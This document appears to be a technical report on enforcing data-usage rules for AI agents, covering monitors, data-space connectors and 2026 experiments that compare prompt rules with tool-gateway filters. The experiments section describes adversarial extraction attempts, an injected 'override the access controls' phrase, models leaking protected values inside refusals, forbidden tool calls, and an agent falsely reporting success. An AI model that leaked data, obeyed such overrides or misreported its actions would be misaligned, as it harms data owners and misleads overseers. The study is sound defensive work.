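The monitor has to accept the run on the upper line because the institute could still delete the records that day. When the clock ticks again, the rule is broken, and the monitor could not have prevented this by refusing any action. Shutting down the institute's software doesn't help, since the file stays on the disk. The monitor can, however, enforce "do not use the records after 31 January" by blocking, because each late use is an action it can refuse. This gives the hospital another reason to write the date into its permission as well as into the duty to delete.

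The outcome changes if the monitor can delete the records itself. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), study monitors that can cause some actions and suppress others. In their running example, a monitor can close a door or keep it closed but can't hold it open, and it can detect knocks but can't prevent them. The rules such a monitor can enforce are still all safety properties, but it can't enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody ever knocks. It also acts only in response to something the system does, so it can't enforce a deadline that passes while the system does nothing.

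Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), removed that restriction. Their monitor, WhyEnf, can issue a command on its own initiative just before each clock tick. One of the rules they formalise is the right to erasure in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR:

```text
ALWAYS, for every category c, data item d and user u:
    deletion_request(c, d, u) → EVENTUALLY[0,30] delete(c, d, u)
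```

The 30 days run from the user's request. If they run from receipt of the data instead, this becomes the hospital's rule. WhyEnf can let the institute delete the records in its own time and, if it has not done so by the last day, issue the deletion command before the final tick. The monitor must receive events in the right order, and the time between two ticks must exceed the time that the system and the monitor need to exchange messages and react. The timing requirement is easy to meet with one tick a day. In a case study on core GDPR rules, WhyEnf enforced every rule in real time with modest overhead. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) introduces a newer tool, EnfGuard, which also handles calculations over many events, as needed to cap the number of records that an agent may read in a week.

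Whether "delete within 30 days" can be enforced depends on what a monitoring program can do to the system that holds the data. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) describes what the system's builder has to supply. The system must check with the monitor before each use so that the monitor can block it, provide an interface through which the monitor can delete specific items, and report every relevant action. An institute that wants to keep its promises can build all of this to avoid breaking them through forgetfulness. A hospital that shares data with the institute still has to trust that it has connected the monitor and hasn't exported a copy somewhere the monitor can't delete it.

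### Purpose is not an event in a log

The hospital's most important rule, that the institute may use the records only for the heart failure study, is the hardest to formalise. In the GDPR specification, an entry in the log looks like this:

```text
uses("website.com", "birthday", "Alice", "advertisement")
```

A monitor can check whether Alice has consented to advertising and block the use if she hasn't. But the website itself supplies the label "advertisement", just as an analyst states the purpose of a request. Other systems attach purposes to job roles, so a doctor may read charts because doctors treat patients, but this doesn't stop a doctor from reading a neighbour's chart out of curiosity.

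In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing asked what would make such a label correct. They answered that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The plan need not succeed, so a doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for treatment even if the test finds nothing.

The main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician sends a patient's record to the practice and says this was for treatment, but the hospital's auditor suspects it was for profit.

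To check, the auditor builds a model of the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of planning under uncertainty. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward r for each action that measures how well it serves the purpose. Someone who plans only for that purpose chooses actions to maximise the expected total:

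```text
E[ Σ γ^i · r(s_i, a_i) ]        with 0 < γ < 1
```

Here s_i and a_i are the state and the action at step i, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12. Taking an X-ray lets the physician make a diagnosis at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send the record to the practice, whose test works with probability 0.8.

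Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear but the physician sent the record anyway before making the diagnosis. If γ is 0.9, a diagnosis straight after the X-ray would have been worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending the record first reduces this to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. Nobody planning only for treatment would have done that, so the auditor has found a breach. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude superfluous actions that don't lower the value, such as sending the record after the diagnosis.

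Now suppose the X-ray was unclear. Sending the record was then the best choice for both treatment and profit. The physician may have thought only of the fee, and the log would look the same. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that it is "practically impossible" to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" rule. This doesn't trouble them much, because a physician who can't be caught is at least doing what a good physician would do. That is less reassuring for data that someone can copy, since a query that is right for the study may also be worth money to a drug company.

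The result is reversed for "not for" rules. If no one planning for profit would have acted as the physician did, the auditor can prove that the physician obeyed a ban on acting for profit. If someone planning for profit might have done the same, the audit is inconclusive. The hospital's wording therefore matters, because an audit can prove some breaches of "only for the heart failure study" and some cases of compliance with "not for marketing".

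The definition fits the way people use the word. Tschantz and colleagues asked participants in an online survey about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a policy that allows this only for treatment. Of the 187 people whose answers they kept, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy when the plan was to treat the patient, even though the treatment failed. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The wording may have helped, since each scenario told participants what the plan was, which an auditor isn't told.

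The definition is hard to apply. Someone has to build the model and quantify how well each action serves the purpose. In a second example, about when doctors may read stored records, a model with only three patients had 16,250 states, and one check took between four and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. The method also assumes a competent planner, so it can't distinguish a physician who sends a record out of confusion from one who sends it for personal gain.

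### An agent that writes out its plan

An agent can write down its plan before it acts, which seems to provide what the physician's auditor lacked. Suppose an analyst at the institute asks an agent for readmission rates by age. The agent writes that it will select the heart failure patients, find those who returned to hospital within a month, group them by age and calculate the rates. Then it starts making tool calls.

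If the log shows a query for home addresses, that query clearly fails the definition, because no sensible plan for calculating readmission rates by age needs addresses. A query for prescriptions is harder to judge, because the study could have a use for them, but so could a drug company.

The written plan is of limited help in such a case. Tschantz and colleagues define purpose by the plan someone actually used to choose their actions. The agent's text is another output of the model, and it has the same role as evidence as the physician's statement that the referral was for treatment. An auditor can check whether the text describes a good way to do the study and whether the tool calls match it, but neither check establishes that the text determined the calls.

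The plan also covers only the task that the agent received. If the analyst secretly works for the drug company and requests readmission rates by age on the company's behalf, there will be nothing wrong with the agent's plan or its queries, because the misuse is part of the analyst's own plan, which nobody has written down.

An auditor could also accuse an agent falsely. Agents repeat failed queries, open files they turn out not to need and take other unnecessary steps. If a test treated every such step as a breach, an inefficient agent would fail constantly. The auditor would have to tolerate some unnecessary steps, and an agent seeking extra data could hide its queries among them.

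The written plan works better as a commitment. The institute could file it with the hospital before the run and agree to a rule that the agent makes only the calls it lists. A tool gateway can enforce that rule by blocking any other call, which would stop an agent that picked up a hidden instruction halfway through. However, an agent can depart from its plan for innocent reasons, so this rule is not a weakened form of the purpose rule in the sense used in *Distributed Usage Control*. The parties would have to agree on it separately and accept that the agent must ask for approval whenever it needs to depart from the plan.

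### The parts of a model's work that a monitor can reach

Schneider's distinctions about programs in general also apply to language models, as do those of Basin and colleagues. Ordinary software handles everything that enters or leaves the model. A monitor in that software can remove a passage before it reaches the context, refuse a tool call before it runs, and hold back an answer before anyone reads it, so these actions are controllable for whoever runs the software. However, the monitor may not recognise a breach. A filter that searches answers for patients' names will miss a description such as "the retired judge from the village who had the transplant".

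Suppose the hospital forbids anyone to infer a patient's HIV status from the prescriptions in the record. The model may make that inference while it works on something else, and the long series of calculations between its input and output contains no separate step for it that a monitor could intercept. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines can record every number in those calculations, but it would then need to know which numbers amount to the forbidden inference, and a detector for that would give a statistical estimate at best. The hospital can instead enforce a stricter rule on something it controls, for example by removing HIV drugs from the records before the model reads them, but the study then has to do without that information.

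How much of this the hospital can reach depends on who runs the software:

| Step | Hospital runs the agent | Institute runs the agent | Developer trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records enter the context or the training data | Can block | Can block only what passes through its own gateway | Can refuse to release the files |
| Tool calls | Can block | Can block only calls to its own gateway | None during training on fixed files |
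| Outputs | Can block before release | Learns what the institute reports | Can test the finished model if it has access |
| What the model infers internally | Can stop the run but can't single out an inference | Can't see | Can't see |

When the hospital runs both the agent and its model, the notification and deletion rules become controllable. The gateway can write a notice for each query, and a monitor can delete the context, logs and saved notes on the last day. The ban on passing records on also becomes controllable if the hospital accepts a rule as strict as "no outside messages after reading a record". The hospital can still check compliance with the purpose rule only through audits.

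When the institute runs the agent and queries the hospital's gateway, the hospital sees what the agent reads but not what the agent sends elsewhere, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on both, such as the ban on messages after a read. The institute can, because both actions pass through its software. The hospital has to rely on logs, audits and penalties for everything that happens after the gateway answers.

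In training, the hospital directly controls the files only until it releases them. After that, only a monitor on the developer's machines could log or block each read. The monitor could also delete the files on day 30, but not what the model's weights have retained from them. The hospital can test the finished model for traces of its records, though the evidence is usually statistical. Unless its contract lets an auditor inspect the developer's training logs, the hospital has to trust that the developer used the records only for the agreed model and not also for another that it never released.

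## How data spaces and large firms enforce usage rules in practice

The hospital can join a data space instead of building its own system for sharing records on agreed terms. It and the institute each install a connector, which negotiates agreements and transfers data on their behalf. The records stay in the hospital's database until a transfer begins, then travel over a private channel between the two organisations. *IDSA Rulebook* (Steinbuss, Chulani and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the principles of the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA). It also describes the Eclipse Dataspace Components (EDC), an open-source project that serves as the reference implementation of the protocol that connectors use to communicate. Catena-X, the car industry's data space, runs on EDC.

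### From offer to transfer

Eitel, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Usage Control in the International Data Space*, set out how two connectors reach an agreement. Applied to the hospital and combined with the way EDC handles transfers, the process looks like this:

1. The hospital describes the records in a catalogue and attaches an ODRL policy. Description and policy together form an offer.
2. The institute's connector finds the offer and sends a request, perhaps asking to keep the records for 60 days instead of 30.
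3. The hospital rejects the request, accepts it or answers with a changed offer.
4. The hospital's connector writes the final agreement. It takes effect once both sides have sent each other exactly the same text.
5. The institute asks for the transfer. The policy decision point in the hospital's connector evaluates the agreement and returns permit or deny.
6. If the answer is permit, the institute receives an access token and the records move.

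Eitel and colleagues expected a person to handle step 3 in most cases, because the answer depends on business knowledge that is hard to put into software.

EDC splits this work between a control plane, which negotiates and decides, and a data plane, which transfers the data. A policy monitor can also stop a transfer that is already running. This is useful for a continuous feed, such as heart monitor readings, because the hospital can stop sending new readings. Stopping the transfer is no longer possible once a file has arrived.

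### Enforcement on the consumer's side

The designers of the International Data Spaces wanted control to continue past that point. In Eitel and colleagues' main example, a parts supplier warns a carmaker about risks in its supply chain and names the sub-suppliers affected. The carmaker may use the names to manage the risk but not for purchasing, since it could otherwise bypass the supplier and buy from the sub-suppliers. It must also delete the data after 14 days.

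Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, developed several tools to enforce such rules. One of them, MYDATA, intercepts data in the connector, which sends every message to a separate MYDATA component before forwarding it. The supplier's component can remove personal details before the message leaves. A second copy at the carmaker checks where the message is going, and lets it through to the risk management system but not to the purchasing system. For deletion, another component, the policy execution point, sends the delete command to the database where the carmaker stored the data.

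MYDATA thus replaces a rule about purpose with a rule about destination. Software can check where data is sent, but a buyer with an account on the risk management system can still look up the sub-suppliers there. Eitel and colleagues also consider having each application declare its purpose to the decision point, but they do not say how to verify the declaration.

LUCON (Logic-based Usage Control) enforces rules based on labels attached to data. *A Survey of Dataspace Connector Implementations* (Dam, Klausner and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts. A service description identifies a group of services, such as all public endpoints, and a flow rule states what happens when labelled data reaches one of them. In the paper's example, the connector drops any message labelled "personal" or "internal" that is bound for a public endpoint. LUCON runs in the Trusted Connector, which keeps each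 application in an isolated container whose only route to the internet is through the connector's core, so an application can't bypass the rule by opening its own connection.

Both tools have to run on the institute's machines if they are to control what the institute does. Eitel and colleagues compare the places where control is possible to the layers of an onion:

| Where the control runs | What it can enforce | What gets past it |
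|---|---|---|
| Provider's connector | When and how often the consumer may fetch data; masking before release | Everything the consumer does afterwards |
| Consumer's connector | Which internal system receives the data | Use of copies stored elsewhere |
| Consumer's storage | Each read from the database; deletion | Data that an application has already read |
| Consumer's application | Movement of data inside the program | Printing and screenshots |
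| Consumer's operating system | Printing and screenshots | A photograph of the screen |

Encryption can control storage without modifying the database. The institute's connector encrypts the records before storing them and keeps the key, so every read has to go through the connector. On 31 January the connector destroys the key. This would also make any encrypted backups unreadable, which an ordinary delete command doesn't do. However, all reads now depend on one component, which may slow them down. The method also doesn't affect text the connector has already decrypted for an agent.

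All of this assumes that the institute runs the software without modifying it. Eitel and colleagues state that usage control relies on existing trust in the other party's machine and does not create that trust. They therefore tie its guarantees to highly trusted platforms, and certification or attestation can provide evidence that a platform is trustworthy.

The connectors available a few years later covered only part of the design. Dam and colleagues used an IDSA report that listed 16 connectors, nine of them as open source, and found public code for four. One implemented nine of the 21 policy classes IDSA had defined. Another, the TRUE Connector, came with usage control switched off, although users had to switch it on to negotiate contracts. A sample policy for the Eclipse connector allowed direct access to everything on offer. These findings date from 2023 and the software has changed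 since, so they are better evidence of how slowly enforcement developed than of what connectors do now.

### What happens to a duty in the Eclipse connector

Lee and Lee examined a recent version of the Eclipse connector in September 2026. It enforces decisions about transfers, but no component changes the content it sends. If the agreement says "anonymise before release", the connector can pass that term to the other party and still deliver the records with every name included. The connector also has no component that carries out a duty to delete data after 30 days.

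In the tested version, the decision point also lacks information about which fields are requested and for what purpose. It has only the participant, the agreement and the time, so it could refuse the institute's request after 31 January but couldn't distinguish a request for ages from one for home addresses.

Lee and Lee then tested whether a duty at least survives negotiation. They used the test environment of Tractus-X, the Catena-X edition of the connector, with the provider and consumer running as separate programs. First they attached a duty written in vocabulary the connector already recognised. The duty appeared in the registered policy, the catalogue offer, and each side's copy of the final agreement, with its operator and value intact.

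Next they tried the kind of duty that an AI agent would call for. Their example was a certificate of origin, a trade document whose fields they had sorted into sensitivity classes. Class F2 contained the identities of the exporter, the recipient and the producer. The duty was to suppress all F2 fields before the data entered an agent's context. The connector refused even to register this policy, because its vocabulary had no such term. So they added one:

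```text
AnonymizeFieldClass eq "F2"
```

This took 18 lines in four existing files, plus a 63-line function and a 35-line schema. The duty then passed through a negotiation and appeared in both copies of the agreement.

The change is encouragingly small, but the new term is not a standard, so a provider can use it only with partners who have made the same change. The agreement also refers to the class, not the fields. A separate local file assigns "exporter" to F2, so editing that file changes what the duty protects. The connector still doesn't remove anything, so Lee and Lee had to build a gateway to do that, and they tested it in separate experiments.

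They also checked whether a consumer could obtain better terms by asking for them. In four negotiations, the consumer requested a wider permission than the one on offer. The provider's connector accepted each request but sent back an agreement with its own published terms, which the consumer's connector rejected because it didn't match the request. No consumer gained a right this way. However, when the provider widened its terms after making an offer, a request that quoted the old offer received the new, wider terms. If a hospital edits its policy, the version in its connector at the moment of agreement therefore applies, even if the request quotes an earlier offer.

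### Two evaluators, one policy

Even when a duty is transmitted intact, the sender's and recipient's systems must interpret it the same way. In 2022 Akaichi and Kirrane found that most usage control frameworks couldn't reason about their policies automatically, usually because the policy languages had no formal semantics, which would define mathematically when a policy is satisfied. They noted that a W3C community group was working on a formal semantics for ODRL. In 2025 Salas, Pareti and colleagues reported in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* that the group's text was still a draft written in ordinary language. Each system that used ODRL had built its own way of evaluating policies.

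Salas and colleagues propose to treat a policy as a query over a log of events. In the simplest version of their definition, a log violates a policy in any of these cases:

```text
permissions:   the log contains an event that no permission matches
prohibitions:  the log contains an event that a prohibition matches
obligations:   some obligation has no matching event in the log
```

Under the first line, any action without a permission is forbidden. Another connector could easily allow whatever the policy doesn't prohibit, and the two would then reach opposite decisions about an action that the policy doesn't mention. Salas and colleagues chose the stricter reading because data sharing requires caution, and they show that a user can get most of the effect of the looser one by adding a general permission.

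The third line can report a violation too early. If someone runs the query on 12 January, the institute still has 19 days to delete the records, but this simple version already reports a violation because the log contains no deletion. The monitors in the work of Basin and colleagues would count the institute as compliant until the deadline had passed. The two approaches agree on a finished log, but an automatic penalty based on the simple version before the deadline would punish an institute that had done nothing wrong.

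The same definitions let software compare two policies before any data moves. The institute writes its intended use as a policy, and a program checks whether it conflicts with the hospital's terms. This would help negotiating agents, which could test a proposal against their principal's terms instead of relying on a language model's interpretation of them.

Tools for evaluating usage rules are improving. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* mentions OVAL, an evaluator with a formal basis that handles both single access decisions and live monitoring. But even a perfect evaluator depends on its log. Salas and colleagues assume that an event missing from the log did not happen, so if the institute deletes the records without logging the deletion, the query reports a breach.

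### Agents as participants

Data spaces are now preparing for AI agents as participants. Polleres, Rincon-Yanez and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Spaces to Agent Spaces*, say it is still unclear how to integrate data spaces with tool-using language models. IDSA is more confident, and argues in a position paper that existing mechanisms are enough if data spaces apply them to agents explicitly and consistently (summarised in Turkmayali, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments*).

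Its main proposal is a delegated agent credential, a digitally signed statement that ties an agent to the organisation legally responsible for it. The connector checks six elements before any transaction:

- the organisation, identified by a cryptographically verified identifier;
- the agent instance, with an identifier that lasts for one session;
- the model that the agent runs on;
- the outside tools that it may use;
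- its purpose, in a machine-readable form that has to fit the provider's ODRL policy;
- its assurance level, a grade of trust backed by test certificates or accreditations.

If the institute's agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the second inherits the first's limits, including its purpose and assurance level. Liability also passes down the chain.

The credential gives the hospital good evidence of whom to hold responsible, but much weaker evidence of what the agent will do. A signature proves that the institute declared "heart failure study" as the purpose, but not that the declaration is true. If the agent then follows a hidden instruction in a patient's record, its behaviour changes but all six elements stay the same. Turkmayali acknowledges the underlying problem, listing hostile inputs and permitted steps that lead to forbidden ones among the pressures that agents put on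 data spaces.

Lee and Lee object to the design for another reason. The connector verifies the credential only once, when it admits the agent, whereas they would evaluate every action under the agreement. The credential also adds a second authority alongside the policy decision point, and the two can give conflicting results. Suppose the institute's agreement ends on 31 January but its agent has a credential that is valid until March. On 1 February the credential check admits the agent but the agreement forbids the use, so someone must have decided in advance which result takes precedence. Their alternative has gaps too, since the stock connector can't yet evaluate individual actions by field or purpose.

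The position paper's most concrete evidence on agents comes from a pilot by the technology company NEC and EverySense Japan. An agent for a data buyer and an agent for a seller negotiated the data's characteristics, sharing conditions and price without human help. According to Turkmayali, they reached agreement in around 80 seconds, and about 95% of negotiations succeeded. The terms were explicit and auditable, but the companies themselves still had to conclude any binding contract.

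This is useful evidence that agents can take over part of step 3, which Eitel and colleagues had expected to need a person. But the agreement rate doesn't measure how good the terms were, since an agent that accepted every proposal would reach 100%. The test also ended with an agreement, reached in 80 seconds, before usage control begins. It therefore doesn't show whether the buyer's systems later kept to the terms or whether a second agent stayed within inherited limits. It also doesn't show how the seller's agent would have coped with a buyer that was trying to deceive it.

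A companion article, *Sharing data better makes AI work better and vice versa* (Turkmayali, 2026), describes three ways for AI systems to draw on a data space: organisations train a model together, one organisation's model uses another's data to answer a question, or agents from several organisations share a task. Turkmayali writes that these patterns already work in practice, but the evidence for agents is weaker than that suggests. In the other pilot in the summary, a German robotics project called RoX, data exchange between companies comes first and the agent layer is still only planned.

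The association's scheme also lacks agreed specifications for basic tasks: declaring that an agent acts for an organisation, publishing a model and its test results as governed assets, and managing chains of delegation across many organisations. The inherited limits are therefore still a design goal. IDSA's rulebook has a chapter on AI agents, but Lee and Lee report that it contains no binding requirements. In one arrangement the rulebook describes, the consumer's client software "guarantees that policies of the data sharing contract will be respected". Someone still has to build the component that enforces those policies, and it would run on the consumer's side.

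### When provider and consumer share an owner

Many of these difficulties disappear inside a single organisation. If the hospital's own research department wants the records, the hospital can put an enforcement point in every system involved and forbid staff to remove it.

The idea of building purpose into a database is older than data spaces. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, trace it to "Hippocratic databases", which attach purposes and patients' consent to the data and check them at each access. A simple way to do this in a data warehouse, the central database that a large organisation uses for analysis, is to create a view for each purpose. A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table:

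```sql
CREATE VIEW heart_failure_study AS
SELECT age, admitted, discharged, medication
FROM patient_records
WHERE diagnosis = 'heart failure'
  AND research_consent = TRUE;
```

The hospital gives researchers access to this view but not to the table behind it. No query from a researcher, or from an agent working for one, can then return a name, an address or the record of a patient who refused consent. This holds whether or not the agent understands the rule or would follow it. If a patient withdraws consent, the next query leaves that patient out.

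The view stops protecting the data when someone saves a result. If a researcher copies the rows into a new table, the copy is no longer tied to the study or affected when a patient later withdraws consent. Meta's Policy Zones system, which the company's engineers described publicly in 2024, addresses this with a form of information-flow control. Engineers label data with the purposes it may be used for, and the system applies the same restrictions to anything programs derive from that data, so a copied table would keep the restrictions of its source. The system can log or block a flow into a place with incompatible rules. Meta has since extended this privacy infrastructure to generative AI products, including its AI glasses.

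Agents make labelling harder even for a firm that owns every machine. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent's data passes through generated queries, intermediate results, tool calls and saved memory before anyone sees an answer. What an agent saves in one session can appear in a different user's session. Files are another weak point because, unlike database tables, they usually have no access rules of their own, and an agent can read in full any file it can open. A labelling system covers these later steps only where its engineers have connected them to it, and a view covers none of them.

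Under common ownership, the research department no longer has to convince the hospital, but the patients have to trust both. Likewise, Meta can check its own programs against its own labels, but users can't check whether the labels are complete or whether "improving our services" fairly described the purpose. An outside regulator or auditor with access to the systems could check both.

### Evidence of compliance after transfer

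The best records of deployments between separate organisations cover the agreement and the transfer. The International Data Spaces design includes a Clearing House, a trusted third party that keeps a log which participants can't alter. It records the results of negotiations, access requests and reported uses. Eitel and colleagues note that it doesn't rule on disputes and needn't see a document's contents. A participant can deposit a hash, a short code calculated from the document, and later use it to prove that the document hasn't changed.

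With such a log, the hospital could prove that the institute accepted the 30-day limit, received the records on 1 January and had its software report a deletion on 30 January. If no report arrived, the hospital would have grounds to ask for an audit. The log couldn't reveal a copy that the institute's software never reported. Under the IDSA principle "Act in good faith, but verify", participants should check that others keep to their contracts, but the hospital can't see the institute's disks through a connector.

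Research on enforcement tools doesn't fill this gap, because it has mostly measured performance. In the survey by Akaichi and Kirrane, frameworks were usually tested for decision speed or memory use. These tests don't show whether enforcement is complete, since a decision point can answer within milliseconds and still miss every copy of the data that leaves by another route. Three frameworks also included an analysis of possible attackers, and only one was compared with another security mechanism. The survey found no common benchmark and a general lack of tools for verifying that a system enforces what the data's owner intended.

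Neither the Japanese pilot nor the negotiation tests by Lee and Lee measured compliance. To do so, a provider could release marked records to a group of consumers under a deletion rule. After the deadline, an auditor would search the consumers' databases, backups, agent logs and saved notes for remaining copies. The search would miss some copies, so it would give only a minimum breach rate.

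## Experiments on rules given to the model and rules applied at the tool call

Suppose the hospital lets the institute's agent query its records on condition that the model never sees a patient's name. The institute could write that condition into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or the hospital's gateway could delete the names from every answer before the model receives it. Researchers compared these two arrangements in several experiments in 2026. In some of them, the experimental design determined part of the result in advance, so the headline numbers need careful reading.

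### Deleting fields before the model reads them

Lee and Lee tested the gateway they had built to carry out the duties that the Eclipse connector only passes on. They used the certificates of origin from their negotiation experiment, where the agreement requires the provider to suppress the F2 fields, which identify the companies involved. The agent may see the other two classes: F0 covers public trade facts, such as the country of origin, and F1 covers commercial quantities, such as weight and declared value. The agent gets certificates through a single query tool, under one of three conditions:

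- Prompt only: the model's instructions state the duty, and nothing else acts on it.
- Tool filtering: a component decides which tools the model can see. The agent is allowed to use the query tool, so the model sees it.
- Compiled: software turns the duty in the agreement into a filter, which deletes the F2 fields from the tool's answer.

Lee and Lee checked at the gateway whether the text being sent to the model contained a protected value. The first round used no model. In 105 test cases, the tool's answer contained protected values in named fields. Those values got through in all 105 cases under each of the first two conditions and in none under the compiled condition.

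Both conditions that failed in 105 out of 105 cases had to fail, because neither an instruction to a model nor a component that only hides tools can remove anything from a database's answer. Those failures are therefore no evidence that models disobey. The software's zero failures are partly a real result, because it had to work out the right filter from the agreement, find the fields when they were nested, repeated or in an unusual order, and leave the permitted fields alone. With 105 cases, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%.

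Lee and Lee then put nine model configurations behind the same gateway: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Some requests were ordinary, and others were meant to extract the protected values.

| Condition | Value reached the model | Value in the answer, ordinary requests | Value in the answer, adversarial requests | Ordinary tasks completed |
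|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 439 of 439 | 5 of 220 | 56 of 219 | 219 of 220 |
| Tool filtering | 439 of 439 | 3 of 220 | 54 of 219 | 219 of 220 |
| Compiled | 0 of 439 | 0 of 220 | 0 of 219 | 219 of 220 |

The two middle columns measure how the models behaved, and most behaved well. Under the prompt-only condition, Qwen produced 47 of the 56 adversarial leaks and all five ordinary ones. The other eight configurations together leaked in 9 of 159 adversarial trials, and three of those eight never leaked.

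The written instruction mostly worked if the hospital's rule is that the agent must not tell anyone the names. If the names must not reach the model at all, the instruction failed every time, even on harmless requests. That failure matters most when another company hosts the model.

A separate study tested what models write once they have a protected value in context. The models leaked the value in 52 of 895 adversarial trials. In 27 of those, the model refused the request but quoted the value in its refusal. Such a refusal might read, "I can't confirm that the exporter is Hansen Ltd". An operator who counted refusals as successes would miss more than half of the leaks.

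The compiled filter also has a serious weakness. It deletes the field called "exporter" but leaves the same name in a remark about where to collect the goods. Lee and Lee set aside 16 harder cases, in which the protected value sat in free text or a scanned attachment, appeared only as a fragment, or could be inferred from permitted fields. Their scoring program, which looks for exact text, could detect the value in seven of these, and the filter let it through in all seven. Lee and Lee consider this their most important result, but they don't know how many real trade documents are like these cases. Patient records contain a lot of free text, so the hospital should expect the problem often.

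### Hiding tools from the agent

A gateway can also control which tools an agent may call. For *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built a registry of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks designed to lead an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one task, an analytics agent receives a message that begins "I'm the CFO. Override the access controls" and asks for an urgent $5,000 refund. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

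| Model | All tools visible, no rule | All tools visible, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models in the first column had no guidance about which tools they were allowed to use, although the abstract presents their rates as disobedience to explicit instructions. The zeros follow from the design, as Uppala acknowledges, because a model that must choose from a list can't choose a tool that isn't on it. A model could still write the name of a tool it had never seen, for instance because of an injected instruction, so the proxy checks permission again when a call arrives.

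The middle column is therefore the experimental finding, and it comes from a harsh test, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. In a second experiment, the models could decline. On 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call 99% of the time, whether it had only the written list or the filter as well. Qwen made no call 35% of the time with the list and 86% with the filter. All three models are also small and well behind the best of late 2026. The 37% figure therefore shows that a written list can fail badly with some models, but it is a poor estimate of how often a list fails with current ones.

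Compared with the written list, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate on permitted tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, even though the proxy never refused a permitted call.

The hospital would need both kinds of control. A tool filter can stop the agent from sending email, but it doesn't affect what a permitted query returns.

### How much a written rule helps

Tests of newer models suggest that written rules help. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was tested on episodes designed to provoke forbidden tool calls. It made them in 98.5% of episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its instructions, though it then also wrongly refused 8.8% of permitted requests. A separate model trained to check each proposed call did better, missing 8.2% of violations and refusing 7.5% of permitted requests, but both rates are still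 too high for a rule about medical records.

The effect of a written rule is also hard to predict. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested the same policy for responding to security incidents on two models, with 200 runs for each model with and without it. The policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 and greatly increased violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. All violations concerned steps that needed human approval. A fixed check outside the model reduced the risk without reducing the share of the task the models covered.

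Such checks matter most where tools carry out any valid request. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents that cancel a booking against company policy and report success. With one inexpensive agent, 78% of the observed failures were of this kind and produced no error message. Gates that read the database before allowing a change prevented a known class of these errors, but added little where the tools already checked their own conditions. A hospital database that already refuses unauthorised queries would therefore gain little from a second gate with the same rule.

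A gate must also get its facts from a source other than the agent. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages but never from the model's own statements, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that a manager has approved.

Rules in the prompt and rules applied at the tool call work well together. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in the prompt "Pretty Please" policies. It recommends using them to guide the agent's planning and adding hard enforcement wherever a rule is concrete enough. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a gate blocked calls and returned the reason to the model. The models rarely tried the same call again, doing so about 4% of the time for the type of rule they resisted most.

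### Rules that drop out of a long context

A written rule can also disappear or lose its conditions before the model acts. Agents accumulate text as they work, and when it no longer fits in the model's context window, the software around the model cuts or summarises the older parts. A rule such as "delete release files only if the check succeeds" might disappear or become "clean up files when appropriate".

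In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed almost 2,000 moments from recorded runs of two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. The replays placed a rule either in a protected area for system instructions or early in the ordinary conversation, and varied how much other text competed for space. The rule survived in the protected area at every level of competing text. When it was in the conversation, what happened to it depended on how the framework shortened text. Some settings dropped the rule, one weakened it in a summary, and others kept it only by exceeding the space limit.

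This shows that rules can get lost, but not that the loss is common or harmful. In the original recordings, the text took up at most about 11% of the available space. In a separate test with five models, the rule was missing or damaged in some runs, but none of the 90 runs produced a forbidden action. The final requests in that test were neutral, so the models had little reason to do anything forbidden.

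This is easy to fix. Before each step, the software can check that every active rule fits in the context and stop if one doesn't. In 25 of 48 overload tests, a method that only reinserted the active rules continued with an incomplete set. With the check added, it stopped in those 25 tests. Rules in a tool gateway avoid the problem because they don't take up space in the context.

### Duties and deadlines outside the model

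The gates described so far mostly permit or forbid actions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) adds obligations and waivers. "Deontic" refers to the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. The paper's prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to the actor, the action and the resource. A policy engine outside the model then permits or prohibits the action. AgenticRei blocks the action if the engine fails or finds no matching rule.

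In one example, a payments agent must get approval from an authority named in the policy before making a high-value payment. If it makes the payment, it must file a report with the US financial regulator within 15 days, unless the customer belongs to an exempt class. The engine can also reason about categories, so a ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once somebody records them as a kind of health information, without a change to the rule. A decision takes less than ten milliseconds.

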